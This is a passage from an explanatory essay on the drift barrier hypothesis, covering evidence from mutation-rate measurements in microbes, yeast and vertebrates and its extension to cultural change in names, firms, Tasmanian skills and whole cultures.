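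Lynch extends the argument to many other traits. An enzyme cannot work faster than molecules reach it by diffusion, and most enzymes work well below this limit. Once an enzyme is fast enough that other steps limit a cell's growth, making it faster adds little to fitness.

Protein stability also has diminishing returns. A protein must fold into the right shape to work, and each fixed increase in the energy holding it together divides the unfolded share by the same factor. If the first increase cuts the unfolded share from 1% to 0.1%, the next cuts it only from 0.1% to 0.01%, a tenth of the benefit. Most mutations make proteins less stable, so Lynch expects proteins to be only slightly more stable than they need to be. He makes the same argument about how strongly the parts of multi-part proteins bind to each other, and about ageing and maximum growth rate.

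A trait may fall short of its physical limit because of a trade-off rather than a drift barrier. An enzyme might lose accuracy as it gains speed, for example. If drift sets the limit, species with a larger Ne should have a better version of the trait than species with a smaller Ne under the same selection. In 2016 Charles Traverse and Howard Ochman tested this kind of prediction for errors in transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. They compared *E. coli* with two bacteria that live inside insects, have much smaller effective populations and have lost several genes that help to keep transcription accurate. The error rates were nearly equal, which the drift barrier does not explain.

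### Small populations can become robust to drift

The good-bad model holds s fixed while Ne changes, but the effects of the available mutations can also differ between large and small populations. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, modelled populations that can evolve either of two good designs. A population reaches the slightly better design through several small improvements, and the other through one large improvement. A small population can retain the large improvement but not the small ones, because drift keeps undoing them.

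With n small steps to the better design, and a fitness difference of ε between the two designs, the population size above which populations mostly end up at the better one is

N = 1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / (2ε),

where κ is the rate of helpful mutations divided by their average benefit. For n = 2 this has the same form as the tipping point in the good-bad model, with ε in place of s and κ in place of v/u. If κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the critical size is about 2,300 for two steps and 20,700 for ten.

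LaBar and Adami then tested the idea in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. They ran 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations, and took the most common program from each. Mutations that reduced fitness by less than 5% made up 11% of all possible single mutations in programs from small populations and 31% in programs from large ones. The average effect of a mutation was almost the same in both. In programs from small populations, more of the possible mutations were neutral, and more were severely harmful but not fatal.

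Next, LaBar and Adami put every program into new populations of only 50 for 1,000 generations. Fitness fell by a median of 1% in programs from small populations and 6% in programs from large ones. They then compared programs of equal fitness from the two groups, in case the small populations had lost less only because they had evolved less far and had fewer improvements to lose. The programs from small populations still had fewer slightly harmful mutations.

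This robustness spread because populations that evolved towards a fragile design lost fitness again until they reached one they could maintain, not because robustness gave its carriers an advantage. Despite this robustness, median fitness was lower in the small populations (1.85) than in the large ones (2.05), partly because small populations produce fewer helpful mutations.

If living species behave the same way, a small population should decline less than the good-bad formula predicts from the mutations found in a large one. This also complicates comparisons between species, because their differences may come partly from the mutations available to each, as well as from how well selection can act on them.

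## Do measured mutation rates fit the drift barrier?

Measured mutation rates fall as Ne rises across bacteria, single-celled eukaryotes, plants and animals, as the drift barrier predicts. Their absolute level is harder to explain, because in one set of calculations every species examined has a rate above the barrier for its Ne, some by a thousandfold or more. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, call the drift barrier the dominant theory of how mutation rates evolve, but add that it leaves a substantial share of the variation unexplained.

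### From microbes to vertebrates

In 2012 Way Sung, Michael Lynch and colleagues compared the rates at which mutation substitutes one nucleotide for another in different species. They multiplied each species' rate per site by its amount of protein-coding DNA to approximate the genome-wide rate of harmful mutations, on which selection acts. This product was lower in species with larger Ne.

Figures that Sung and colleagues published in 2016 show why it matters to multiply the mutation rate by the amount of coding DNA. *Paramecium tetraurelia*, a single-celled eukaryote, has a rate of 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ substitutions per site per generation, about a tenth of the rate in *E. coli*. But it has about 15 times as much coding DNA, so both species gain roughly one new coding mutation per thousand cell divisions. Their estimated Ne is also similar, about 100 million for *Paramecium* and 180 million for *E.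 coli*. Humans, with an estimated Ne of 20,000, gain about one coding mutation for every two copies of the genome passed on.

The human mutation rate per site is about 700 times that of *Paramecium*. The bacterium *Mesoplasma florum*, whose Ne is only about a million, has nearly the human rate, so the pattern is not just a contrast between microbes and animals.

In their 2016 paper, Sung and colleagues tested the same prediction on insertions and deletions of DNA (indels). Indels usually arise when a DNA strand slips or breaks, whereas most substitutions arise when the copying enzyme inserts the wrong nucleotide. Cells repair the two kinds of error partly with different enzymes. The team ran new mutation-accumulation experiments on three bacteria, sequencing 115 lines after roughly 5,800 to 7,200 generations, and added published data to reach 15 species. On logarithmic scales, Ne accounted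 for 89% of the variation in indels per genome, or 83% after a correction for shared ancestry.

Among single-celled species alone, Ne still accounted for 66% of the variation in mutation rate. The number of cell divisions per generation can't explain these differences, because a generation in these species is one cell division. It might explain why animals have high rates per generation, since the cells leading to eggs and sperm divide many times.

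The slope fits less well. If drift and selection against harmful mutations alone set the genome-wide rate, the rate should fall tenfold for every tenfold increase in Ne. In the indel data it falls about 5.4-fold, or 7.4-fold when Sung and colleagues also counted non-coding DNA under selection. Random errors in Ne estimates flatten the slope, so the true relationship could be steeper, but the data don't establish the proportionality that the theory predicts.

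### Does dividing by the mutation rate create the pattern?

Researchers usually estimate Ne by dividing silent diversity by a multiple of the mutation rate, so an overestimate of the rate leads to an underestimate of Ne. Such errors produce a negative correlation between the two estimates even if the true values are uncorrelated.

*Paramecium* and the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* show how much an estimate of Ne depends on the mutation rate that silent diversity is divided by. Both have a silent diversity of 0.008, yet Sung and colleagues estimate an Ne about 350 times larger for *Paramecium*, entirely because its mutation rate is that much lower. If both rates are right, the difference in Ne is real, because a species that mutates slowly needs more generations to build up the same diversity. If a rate is wrong, the estimate of Ne is wrong by the same factor in the opposite direction.

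Sung and colleagues reply that measurement errors are far too small to create the pattern. A twofold or threefold error hardly matters when the rates differ 700-fold. It would matter much more among animals, whose rates per site differ only about tenfold.

The indel result only partly avoids this problem. Sung and colleagues calculated Ne from the substitution rate, so chance errors in counting indels don't affect it. But both rates usually come from the same lines over the same number of generations, so a mistake in the number of generations would shift both. A real change in the species would also shift both. Diversity reflects the average mutation rate over a very long period, while an experiment measures the rate of one strain today. If a repair gene had recently deteriorated, the measured indel and substitution rates would both be higher than their long-term averages, and the calculated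 Ne would be too low.

Comparing mutation rates directly with diversity avoids having to estimate Ne by dividing diversity by the mutation rate. If the mutation rate had nothing to do with Ne, species that mutate faster should have more diversity. Sung and colleagues instead found a marginal negative correlation. Their figures for the 15 species give a correlation of about −0.47 between the logarithms of the two, and it is also negative within the seven bacteria and within the eight eukaryotes. The samples are too small for any of these correlations to be convincing alone, but the drift barrier predicts a negative correlation, and errors in the mutation rate can't produce one.

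Liu and Zhang (2021) raise two further problems in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. First, selection on silent sites may reduce diversity most in large populations, which would lead geneticists to underestimate the largest values of Ne. Second, species with a larger Ne tend to have less coding DNA, so multiplying the rate per site by the amount of coding DNA produces part of the negative correlation with Ne, whatever the mutation rates are.

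Experiments in which the researcher sets the population size also escape the circularity, and so do comparisons that don't use Ne at all.

### Yeast with selection nearly switched off

Liu and Zhang started 96 lines from one laboratory strain of baker's yeast. To make mutations accumulate faster, they deleted *MSH2*, a gene needed for mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors. Over about 1,500 generations they reduced each line to a single cell 80 times, which kept its Ne at about 10. The 93 lines that survived had an average of 879 new mutations each, and their growth was 41% slower.

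If yeast had been at its drift barrier, random mutations should have made its DNA copying and repair less accurate in most lines, with only occasional small improvements. If some other force had been holding its mutation rate above the barrier, large reductions in the rate should also have been common.

Liu and Zhang restored *MSH2* and measured how often cells became resistant to canavanine, a poison that kills yeast unless a mutation has disabled the gene *CAN1*. They obtained usable results for 44 lines. The rate was significantly higher than the ancestor's in 19 lines and significantly lower in 13. All 13 reductions were at least 40%, and ten were at least 50%. They checked 16 lines with a second round of mutation accumulation and sequencing, and the results mostly agreed with the first measurements. The average rate across the lines rose, so mutation bias was upward, as the drift-barrier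 hypothesis assumes. But reductions were much larger and more frequent than the hypothesis predicts for a species at the barrier.

The figure of more than 3,000 times the barrier comes from a separate calculation. Liu and Zhang assumed that a typical antimutator lowers the mutation rate by a tenth. In a diploid that rarely has sex, this gives it a selective advantage of 2 × 0.1 × U, where U is the number of mutations per functional genome per generation. Setting this advantage equal to 1/Ne gives a barrier of U = 5/Ne, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ when Ne is 10 million. The observed U is 0.0017, about 3,400 times as high. For sexual species, they assumed that each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1% and allowed generously for mutation bias.

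| Species | Ne | Calculated barrier (U) | Observed U | Observed / barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 10,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Green alga (*Chlamydomonas*) | 40,000,000 | 0.000038 | 0.038 | 1,000 |
| Fruit fly | 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 130 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |

The gap is much less certain for animals than for yeast. In a sexual species the barrier is inversely proportional to the harm done by each mutation. In the model of human mutators described earlier, Saeidi and colleagues assumed a harm of 0.05% per mutation instead of 1%. That value raises the human barrier 20-fold, to about 3, almost exactly the observed rate. With the same value, the mouse's rate is about twice its barrier and the fly's about six times.

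In yeast, the harm done by each mutation cancels out of the calculation, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the result, but the assumed effect of a typical antimutator does. It would have to lower the mutation rate by only about 0.003% for the observed rate to be at the barrier. Even if yeast reproduced sexually as often as animals do, Liu and Zhang's formula for sexual species would put the barrier at about a tenth of the observed rate.

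*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (Wei, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defends the drift barrier against this study. One objection is that the yeast lines collected an unnatural mixture of mutations. Deleting *MSH2* raised the indel rate 580-fold and the substitution rate only 16-fold, so 87% of the mutations were indels, which usually destroy any gene they fall inside. This is a good reason not to treat 19 increases to 13 reductions as the natural ratio. However, wild yeast also loses genes by mutation. If losing a gene could nearly halve the mutation rate without otherwise reducing fitness, selection in a population of ten million should have spread that loss long ago.

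Wei and colleagues also point out that a mutation rate should fluctuate around its barrier by at least several-fold, because selection against a mutator begins only after it accumulates harmful mutations. This could explain why the mutation rates of some strains can fall substantially. It doesn't explain a gap of more than a thousandfold, or why all nine species in Liu and Zhang's comparison are above the barrier. In support, Wei and colleagues count 10 of 13 yeast isolates with higher rates than the ancestor and put the average reduction at 23%. Those numbers differ from Liu and Zhang's main result, in which 13 of 44 lines had significant reductions of 40% or more.

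Yeast's mutation rate could stay above the barrier because a gene that raises it is useful in other ways. Liu and Zhang looked for genes whose loss lowers the mutation rate and found one, *PSP2*, whose deletion reduced the rate by 42%. With U = 0.0017, a reduction of that size would raise fitness by about 0.14% in a diploid that rarely has sex, which is 14,000 times the drift threshold of 1/Ne. But *PSP2* also helps starving cells recycle their own contents, and without it yeast grows more slowly in some conditions and faster in others. If these other effects of deletion lowered fitness by more than 0.14% overall, selection would keep the gene, and with it the higher mutation rate.

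Liu and Zhang favour the explanation that the mutation rate stays above the barrier because greater accuracy directly slows growth. They didn't establish that the slower growth and the lower mutation rate have the same cause. According to Lafond and colleagues, the only well-supported examples of such an effect are in RNA viruses, whose copying enzymes are slower when they are more accurate. The yeast data are therefore better evidence that something keeps the mutation rate high than of what it is.

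Liu and Zhang also compared seven natural yeast strains. If the mutation rate drifted freely, it should vary among these strains at least 540 times more than it does. Even the mutations that lower the rate would produce at least 300 times the observed variation if they were neutral. They infer that selection removes variants that raise the rate and also those that lower it, and the drift barrier does not predict the latter.

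### Bacteria in large and small populations

Wei and colleagues grew a normal strain of *E. coli* and one without mismatch repair for 1,000 days, controlling population size by how much of each culture they moved to fresh medium. They then measured the mutation rates of 44 clones from 22 populations, using about 25 mutation-accumulation lines per clone. The table gives the results for the cultures they moved every day.

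| Share moved each day | Ne | Generations in 1,000 days | Substitution rate, normal strain | Substitution rate, strain without mismatch repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 billion | 3,300 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.5 million | 13,300 | 1.3 times the original | Down 17% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,300 | 23,300 | 1.5 times the original | Down 42% |

In the normal strain, the rate rose most where Ne was smallest, as the drift barrier predicts. The size of the rise also fits. The normal strain has about 0.0014 substitutions per generation in its coding DNA, so a mutator that raises the rate by half adds 0.0007. In an asexual population the mutator's disadvantage can be no larger than that, which is just below the threshold of 0.0008 at Ne = 1,300, so selection could barely act on it.

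The strain without mismatch repair started with almost 70 times as many substitutions, about 0.09 per generation. Cutting that rate by 42% could give a selective advantage of up to 0.04, which is 50 times the threshold, so selection could favour the cut even in the smallest populations. At the same Ne, the mutation rate can therefore rise in one strain and fall in the other, depending on whether each starts above or below the barrier.

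The middle row is harder to explain, because at an Ne of 7.5 million selection should act strongly against a mutator that raises the mutation rate by 30%. But the statistical support for this rise was weak, and the mutators may have spread along with beneficial mutations. The experiment also didn't vary Ne alone. The smallest populations went through seven times as many generations as the largest, so their rates had more time to change in either direction.

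The largest changes came in populations that Wei and colleagues fed only every ten days, where the normal strain's average substitution rate rose 121-fold. Four of these populations had mutations in mismatch-repair genes, detectable within 59 to 99 generations. In populations fed every 100 days, which presumably had a slightly smaller Ne, the rate rose only modestly or not at all. The drift barrier can't fully explain why the rate rose most at the intermediate feeding interval. Wei and colleagues suggest that beneficial mutations carried the mutators to high frequency, and that this happens most easily when conditions change at an intermediate pace.

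Beneficial mutations can reverse the expected effect of population size. Liu and Zhang cite an experiment in which a mutator strain of yeast overtook the normal strain within about 250 generations in large mixed cultures but not in small ones. Large populations produce beneficial mutations more often, so mutators have more chances to spread with one. The mutators may not last, though. Lafond and colleagues describe an *E. coli* population in which a mutator raised the mutation rate 150-fold, and within about 10,000 generations two separate mutations had arisen that each halved it.

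### Is it population size or generation time in vertebrates?

Mutation rates per site per generation range from roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ across animals, although generation times vary a thousandfold. De Manuel and colleagues compiled these estimates, mostly from sequencing parents and their offspring. They warn that researchers may adjust the filters that separate new mutations from sequencing errors until the result looks reasonable, which would make species seem more alike. They doubt that this explains the narrow range, because rates inferred from DNA differences between species show a similar pattern.

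de Manuel and colleagues accept that the drift barrier is consistent with the difference of two to three orders of magnitude between single-celled eukaryotes and vertebrates. Whether it explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, is less clear to them. Ne varies much less within these groups, so it has less to explain and other causes have more room to hide its effect.

In 2023 Lucie Bergeron and colleagues compared 55 vertebrate species and found that those with a larger Ne over the past million years had significantly lower mutation rates, even after correcting for shared ancestry. But the rate was also higher in species that mature late and have long generations, and lower in those with many offspring. These traits tend to vary with population size, so any of them could be responsible for the differences in mutation rate. Lafond and colleagues report that Weinstein and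 Roy tried to separate these effects in 2026 with path analysis, a statistical method that compares possible chains of cause and effect. In the best-supported model, generation time affected both Ne and the mutation rate, and Ne had no separate effect on the rate.

This is direct but not decisive evidence against the drift barrier as an explanation within vertebrates. Estimates of past Ne normally depend on a mutation rate. Ne is also harder to measure than generation time, and a statistical model with two correlated causes tends to understate the effect of the one measured with more noise.

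Zhu and colleagues combine Ne and generation time. They divide the mutations a parent passes on into those that arise before puberty, mostly in the embryo, and those added in eggs and sperm in each later year. Selection against a mutator that acts in the embryo depends on Ne alone, while selection against one that acts every year depends on Ne multiplied by generation time, which tends to be larger in long-lived species.

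Data from eight mammals fit both predictions. Humans have 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ early mutations per site, compared with 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ in mice, whose Ne is larger. After puberty, humans add 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year and mice 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, almost five times as many. The trend in the yearly rate depends heavily on the mouse. The correlation between yearly rate and generation time, calculated from the published values on logarithmic scales, is about −0.6 across all eight species and about −0.25 without the mouse. Zhu and colleagues also mention other possible causes, including faster metabolism and higher sperm production in animals that breed quickly.

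These comparisons with generation time don't use Ne, so they avoid the circularity. Another of the paper's results does not. It shows the yearly mutation rate falling as Ne × g rises, where g is the generation time, but Ne in this analysis is diversity divided by four times the mutation rate per generation, u. The yearly rate is u/g, so

(Ne × g) × (u/g) = Ne × u = diversity/4.

If all species had the same diversity, mutation rate and estimated effective population size would be perfectly inversely related regardless of the biology. The result adds little to the comparisons with generation time.

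Across mammals, longer-lived species have lower yearly mutation rates in the lining of the colon, just as species with longer generations have lower inherited mutation rates per year. Many of the same repair enzymes protect colon cells and germ cells, so selection against cancer could lower inherited mutation rates too. Blood stem cells in humans and mice don't follow this pattern, and de Manuel and colleagues expect more exceptions as data on other tissues arrive.

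The Atlantic herring seems to fit the drift barrier. In 2017 Chungang Feng, Leif Andersson and colleagues sequenced four parents and 12 offspring and estimated a mutation rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, about a sixth of the human rate and then the lowest known in a vertebrate. The herring is also one of the most abundant vertebrates. But its genetic diversity is only about 0.3%, which gives an Ne of roughly 400,000, a tiny fraction of the number of fish. That estimate also depends heavily on the low mutation rate, since the human rate would have given about 60,000. The herring is therefore weaker evidence for the drift barrier than its abundance suggests.

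### Asexual species, ploidy and a fungus

Under the drift barrier, asexual lineages should have lower mutation rates than sexual ones with the same Ne. In the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, however, asexual lineages have a higher rate (10.2 × 10⁻⁹ substitutions per site per generation) than lineages that sometimes have sex (4.3 × 10⁻⁹). In *Caenorhabditis* worms, two self-fertilising species, in which recombination is less effective, have about half the mutation rate of an outcrossing species, although the outcrossing species has the larger Ne.

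Lafond and colleagues suggest that *Daphnia*'s asexual lineages may have an Ne so low that drift outweighs the stronger selection on mutators. That would reconcile the *Daphnia* result with the theory, but explaining the worm result would then require the reverse, with stronger selection outweighing a smaller Ne. Unless researchers measure both effects and put them in one model, the theory can fit either result, so neither is a strong test. The *Daphnia* comparison also rests on only seven mutation-accumulation lines.

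Comparisons of silent changes between related species agree with the *Daphnia* results. Lafond and colleagues list six significant differences, and in all six the asexual or self-fertilising lineage has accumulated more changes. Shorter generations could explain some of these cases.

The lowest known mutation rates are in *Paramecium* and other ciliates that have sex only occasionally. Lafond and colleagues' simulations suggest a possible reason. In a population that had sex once every 100 generations, an antimutator was as likely to fix as in a fully asexual one, and about three times as likely as a common approximation predicts. Occasional sex also produced individuals with two copies of the antimutator, which lowered the mutation rate further.

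A better test uses ploidy, the number of genome copies in a cell. Selection should improve DNA copying and repair most in the ploidy state a species usually lives in. Baker's yeast is usually diploid, and Lafond and colleagues cite measurements in which its diploid cells mutate less than haploid cells with the same genes. Fission yeast is usually haploid, and its haploid cells mutate less. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of Ne, so it avoids the circularity objection. However, Liu and Zhang found similar rates in the haploid and diploid forms of their own strain of baker's yeast. Any theory in which selection maintains accuracy would also make the same prediction.

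The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* fits the drift barrier poorly. In 2020 Wang and colleagues reported that it has the highest known mutation rate of any cellular organism, because a defence against transposable elements heavily mutates repeated DNA sequences. Drift may have little to do with this rate. If disabling the elements benefits the fungus more than the extra mutations harm it, selection would maintain a high mutation rate even in a very large population.

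## Does the drift limit apply to cultures, firms and other things that are not genes?

The formulas for the drift limit don't depend on DNA, so the limit applies to anything that makes copies, passes its differences on to them and competes for a limited number of places. Surnames and first names meet these conditions well enough for genetic models to be useful. Firms and whole cultures mostly don't, because they copy themselves poorly and seldom replace one another.

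### What the mathematics needs

The Wright-Fisher model requires N places, each filled by a copy of an earlier occupant, and some rate of copying error. Kimura's formula adds a constant difference, s, between variants in their expected number of copies. The copied item could be a word instead of a gene. *Words as alleles* shows that if people learn words by Bayesian inference (updating prior expectations with what they hear), word transmission is mathematically equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model.

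To find out whether selection is acting on a trait, and how strongly, biologists often use an equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains that Price wanted it to cover selection of every kind, including a shopper picking the best apples from a grocer's stock. Suppose type i makes up a share pᵢ of a population and has a trait value zᵢ. Later, its descendants make up a share pᵢ′ and have an average trait value zᵢ′. The change in the population's average trait is then

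Σ pᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ pᵢzᵢ = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)zᵢ + Σ pᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

The relative fitness of a type, wᵢ, is pᵢ′/pᵢ, the factor by which its share grows. The first sum on the right is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive if types with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second is the average difference between descendants and their ancestors. So

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + average change in transmission.

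Suppose half of 100 firms share profits with their staff. These firms leave 1.1 successors each on average, and the others leave 0.9. The covariance between profit-sharing and number of successors is 0.05, so perfect copying would raise the share of profit-sharing firms from 50% to 55%. But if one in five successors of profit-sharing firms drops the practice, and no other firm takes it up, the transmission term is 0.55 × (−0.2) = −0.11. The share then falls to 44% even though selection favours the practice. Poor copying has the same effect as mutation bias in genes.

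The Price equation is true of any population, so it can't show by itself whether luck caused a change. It uses the number of descendants each type actually left, which depends partly on chance. If all the firms had the same prospects and successors copied them at random, the covariance would average zero but would typically be about σ/√N above or below it, where σ is the standard deviation of the trait. Here σ is 0.5 and N is 100, so luck alone would typically move the share by about 0.05 in one generation, as much as selection does in the example.

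### Yudkowsky's conditions

People sometimes argue that evolution must continue wherever competitors with heritable traits share limited resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that these conditions don't determine how much selection there is. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, listed what a population needs for selection to build complex adaptations:

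1. Its members replicate.
2. They differ substantially in their characteristics.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The link between characteristics and reproduction persists.
5. Descendants inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New members frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of this continues through many generations.

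Firms compete, go bankrupt and occasionally create spin-offs, but Yudkowsky argued that they fail the later conditions. Much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who don't divide when the company does. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million nucleotides.

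According to Yudkowsky, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, which matches the fixation time formula given earlier, (2/s) × ln N, for a population of 100,000. He estimates that corporations have had at most ten generations. Over ten generations, a 3% advantage changes the ratio of two types by only 34%, even with perfect copying. Bankruptcy removes badly run firms, but Yudkowsky attributes the complicated features of the survivors mainly to the people who designed them.

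Accurate copying is not enough for selection either. Yudkowsky considers self-replicating machines whose instructions are encrypted, so that a single error produces a broken machine instead of a slightly different one. The working machines are then nearly identical, which leaves almost no variation for selection or drift to act on. Their tiny remaining differences might correlate perfectly with reproduction, but the covariance would still be close to zero because it also depends on the size of the differences. In his example, a faulty machine copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. That is an advantage of about one part in a hundred million, which selection could hardly act on in a population much smaller than a hundred million.

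Slow turnover would also stop the process. Machines that double in number each generation soon run out of material, after which a new one can appear only when an old one disappears. If the machines are durable, Yudkowsky thinks less than one more generation might pass before the Sun dies.

The fourth condition, a persistent link between characteristics and reproduction, can fail in human families. In many societies, high-ranking men have more children. Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, looked for a lasting effect of this in the Y chromosomes of men in 41 Indonesian villages. If sons inherited their fathers' success, a few male lines should have become unusually common. In 36 of the villages, the pattern was indistinguishable from drift. Lansing and Cox infer that dominance rarely stayed in the same family for long. In a published comment on the article, the geneticist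 Evelyne Heyer warned that two processes can cancel out and look neutral, as population growth and inherited differences in family size did in Quebec.

### Sorting needs fewer generations

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post accepted that his conditions may be necessary for complex adaptations, but pointed out that selection can have large effects without creating anything complex. The commenter imagined replicating machines with a circuit that limits how much they copy themselves. If one machine loses the circuit, its descendants can take over in a single step of selection.

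A type that makes up one in a million of a population of a billion reaches half the population in about 145 generations if it has a 10% advantage, and in 20 if it leaves twice as many descendants as its rivals. A complex adaptation that required a hundred successive changes, each taking 768 generations to spread, would take far longer, about 77,000 generations, not counting the wait for each change to arise.

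Sorting among existing types doesn't require reproduction. Suppose 50 careful and 50 reckless firms enter a recession, and each careful firm has a 10% chance of failing and each reckless firm a 20% chance. The expected share of careful firms among the survivors rises from 50% to 52.9%, but chance typically moves that share by about 2.1 percentage points either way. With 10,000 firms, the chance variation falls to about 0.2 points, and the share of careful firms will almost certainly rise.

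As the commenter points out, sorting doesn't require many generations or building anything new, but it still has to overcome chance. In the example, the type with a 10% advantage wins so reliably because it starts with 1,000 copies instead of one.

Another commenter noted that firms also copy each other, so a successful idea can spread between them without any firm reproducing. The practice itself then replicates, and it can go through many more generations than the firms do. It is less clear how reliably good practices spread. A third commenter replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control despite decades of advocacy.

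### Names, pots and dogs

First names seem a good place to look for drift in culture, because parents copy them exactly and one name works about as well as another. Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, studied the 1,000 most common American names for each sex in each decade of the twentieth century. They simulated the names with a Wright-Fisher model in which a small fraction of babies received a new name.

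The simulation closely matched the real distribution, in which a few names are very common and many are rare. The match held for a century, even as the population more than tripled and most of the popular names changed. The frequencies of names first listed in the 1910s also spread out over time while their average stayed about the same, as drift predicts. Hahn and Bentley concluded that preference and selection were not needed to explain the pattern.

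*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) extended the model to patent citations and to pottery from farming settlements in Germany's Merzbach valley, occupied from about 5300 to 4850 BC. Archaeologists had sorted the pottery decorations into 35 motifs, and the number in use rose and fell roughly in proportion to the number of occupied houses, as expected if people copied motifs at random and invented new ones at a constant rate. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that the model also fitted 50 years of data on the popularity of dog breeds in the United States, except for some large changes in particular breeds.

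A good fit to the neutral distribution doesn't prove neutrality, because selection can produce the same distribution. Bentley and Hahn made this point themselves in a comment on Lansing and Cox, citing Gillespie's 1977 proof that a simple model of balancing selection, which keeps several variants in a population, gives exactly the neutral distribution. They argued that researchers also need evidence about how the copying happens. In another comment, the biologist Marcus Feldman added that there is no single neutral distribution to test against, because the expected pattern depends on how new variants are assumed to arise.

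O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, derived the neutral distribution and compared it with a complete set of Australian baby names. The common names fitted, but the full set, with its rare names, did not. A model in which new names are at a disadvantage matched all of the data. Hahn and Bentley had used only the top 1,000 names, which left out the rare names most likely to reveal a departure from drift.

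Changes over time provide a stronger test. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, followed the names of 245 million Americans and estimated how a name's growth rate depends on its popularity. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6%. Names in France, Norway and the Netherlands showed a similar pattern. Biblical names did better than others at every level of popularity.

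By Hahn and Bentley's figures, about 3.6 million babies were born in America each year in the 1990s. If Ne were that large, a growth rate of 1.4% would be about 50,000 times the drift threshold of 1/Ne. Even if Ne were a thousand times smaller, it would be 50 times the threshold. The earlier comparison of distributions failed to detect selection this strong, so a fit of that kind is weak evidence that drift dominates.

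O'Dwyer and Kandler found a disadvantage for new names, whereas Newberry and Plotkin found an advantage for rare ones. Both could be right, because Newberry and Plotkin left out names with frequencies below one in 10,000, where most new names start.

Newberry and Plotkin found that the rarest dog breeds grew by 16% a year on average. They could reproduce this growth, and the booms and busts in breeds' popularity, by assuming that owners prefer newer breeds.

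Surnames come closer to real drift. *You Name It* reports that a drift model describes Norwegian surnames quite well but not first names. This makes sense because children usually receive a surname automatically, while parents choose a first name and often avoid one that has become too common. Random copying is still a useful baseline, and *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026) examines the names of popes for random copying, conformity and anti-conformity.

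### Did Tasmania lose skills because its population was small?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that over the next 8,000 years or so Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills, probably including making bone tools and warm clothing. He attributed the losses to the small number of people who could learn from one another.

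In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies are usually worse than the original by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally someone surpasses the teacher. A larger population has more learners and so a better chance of an exceptional one. With the distribution Henrich used, average skill changes each generation by

β × (0.577 + ln N) − α.

Skill improves if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if N is smaller. A simple skill, with α five times β, needs about 80 people, a harder one with a ratio of eight needs about 1,700, and one with a ratio of ten needs about 12,000. A society of 4,000 would keep improving at the first two and gradually lose the third.

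This resembles the drift barrier, but selection here is strong enough to favour the most skilled, since everyone recognises the best person and tries to learn from them. The skill declines because too few learners do better than their teacher.

Skills can also disappear by chance. If each person independently has a 1% chance of learning a rare craft, nobody learns it about 37% of the time in a group of 100, and about once in 23,000 times in a group of 1,000. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* includes both random loss and incomplete transmission in what it calls the Tasmanian effect.

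The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed Henrich's explanation in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He noted that the explanation predicts more complex tools in larger populations, and asked whether Tasmanian technology was simply adequate for its users. Henrich (2006) replied that by "skill" he had meant knowledge as well as technique. Read answered in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that data from hunter-gatherer groups contradict the model. Read and Andersson add in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the model works only if some people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

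If learners choose a teacher at random, the ln N term disappears, and a hard skill declines by the same average amount in a population of any size. Henrich's result therefore depends on learners being able to identify and reach the best practitioner, which is harder in a large, scattered population. Tasmania is also a single case, and a toolkit can become simpler because people no longer need parts of it. Small groups do risk losing skills that few people practise, but it is unsettled whether this explains what happened in Tasmania.

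### Hanson's "cultural drift"

The economist Robin Hanson makes a different argument about whole cultures in *Our Big Oops*. He says that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease quickly eliminated those that adopted harmful customs. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then largely into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, while activists change their norms quickly for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Hanson expects these norms to become increasingly harmful to their cultures, and his main example is falling fertility. He exempts technology and business practices, because individuals and firms can still vary them easily and copy what works.

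The Price equation can express Hanson's argument if each culture counts as a member of the population. The covariance term is large only if cultures differ and some grow at the expense of others. Hanson claims that both kinds of difference have shrunk, while the transmission term, which covers change inside each culture, has grown.

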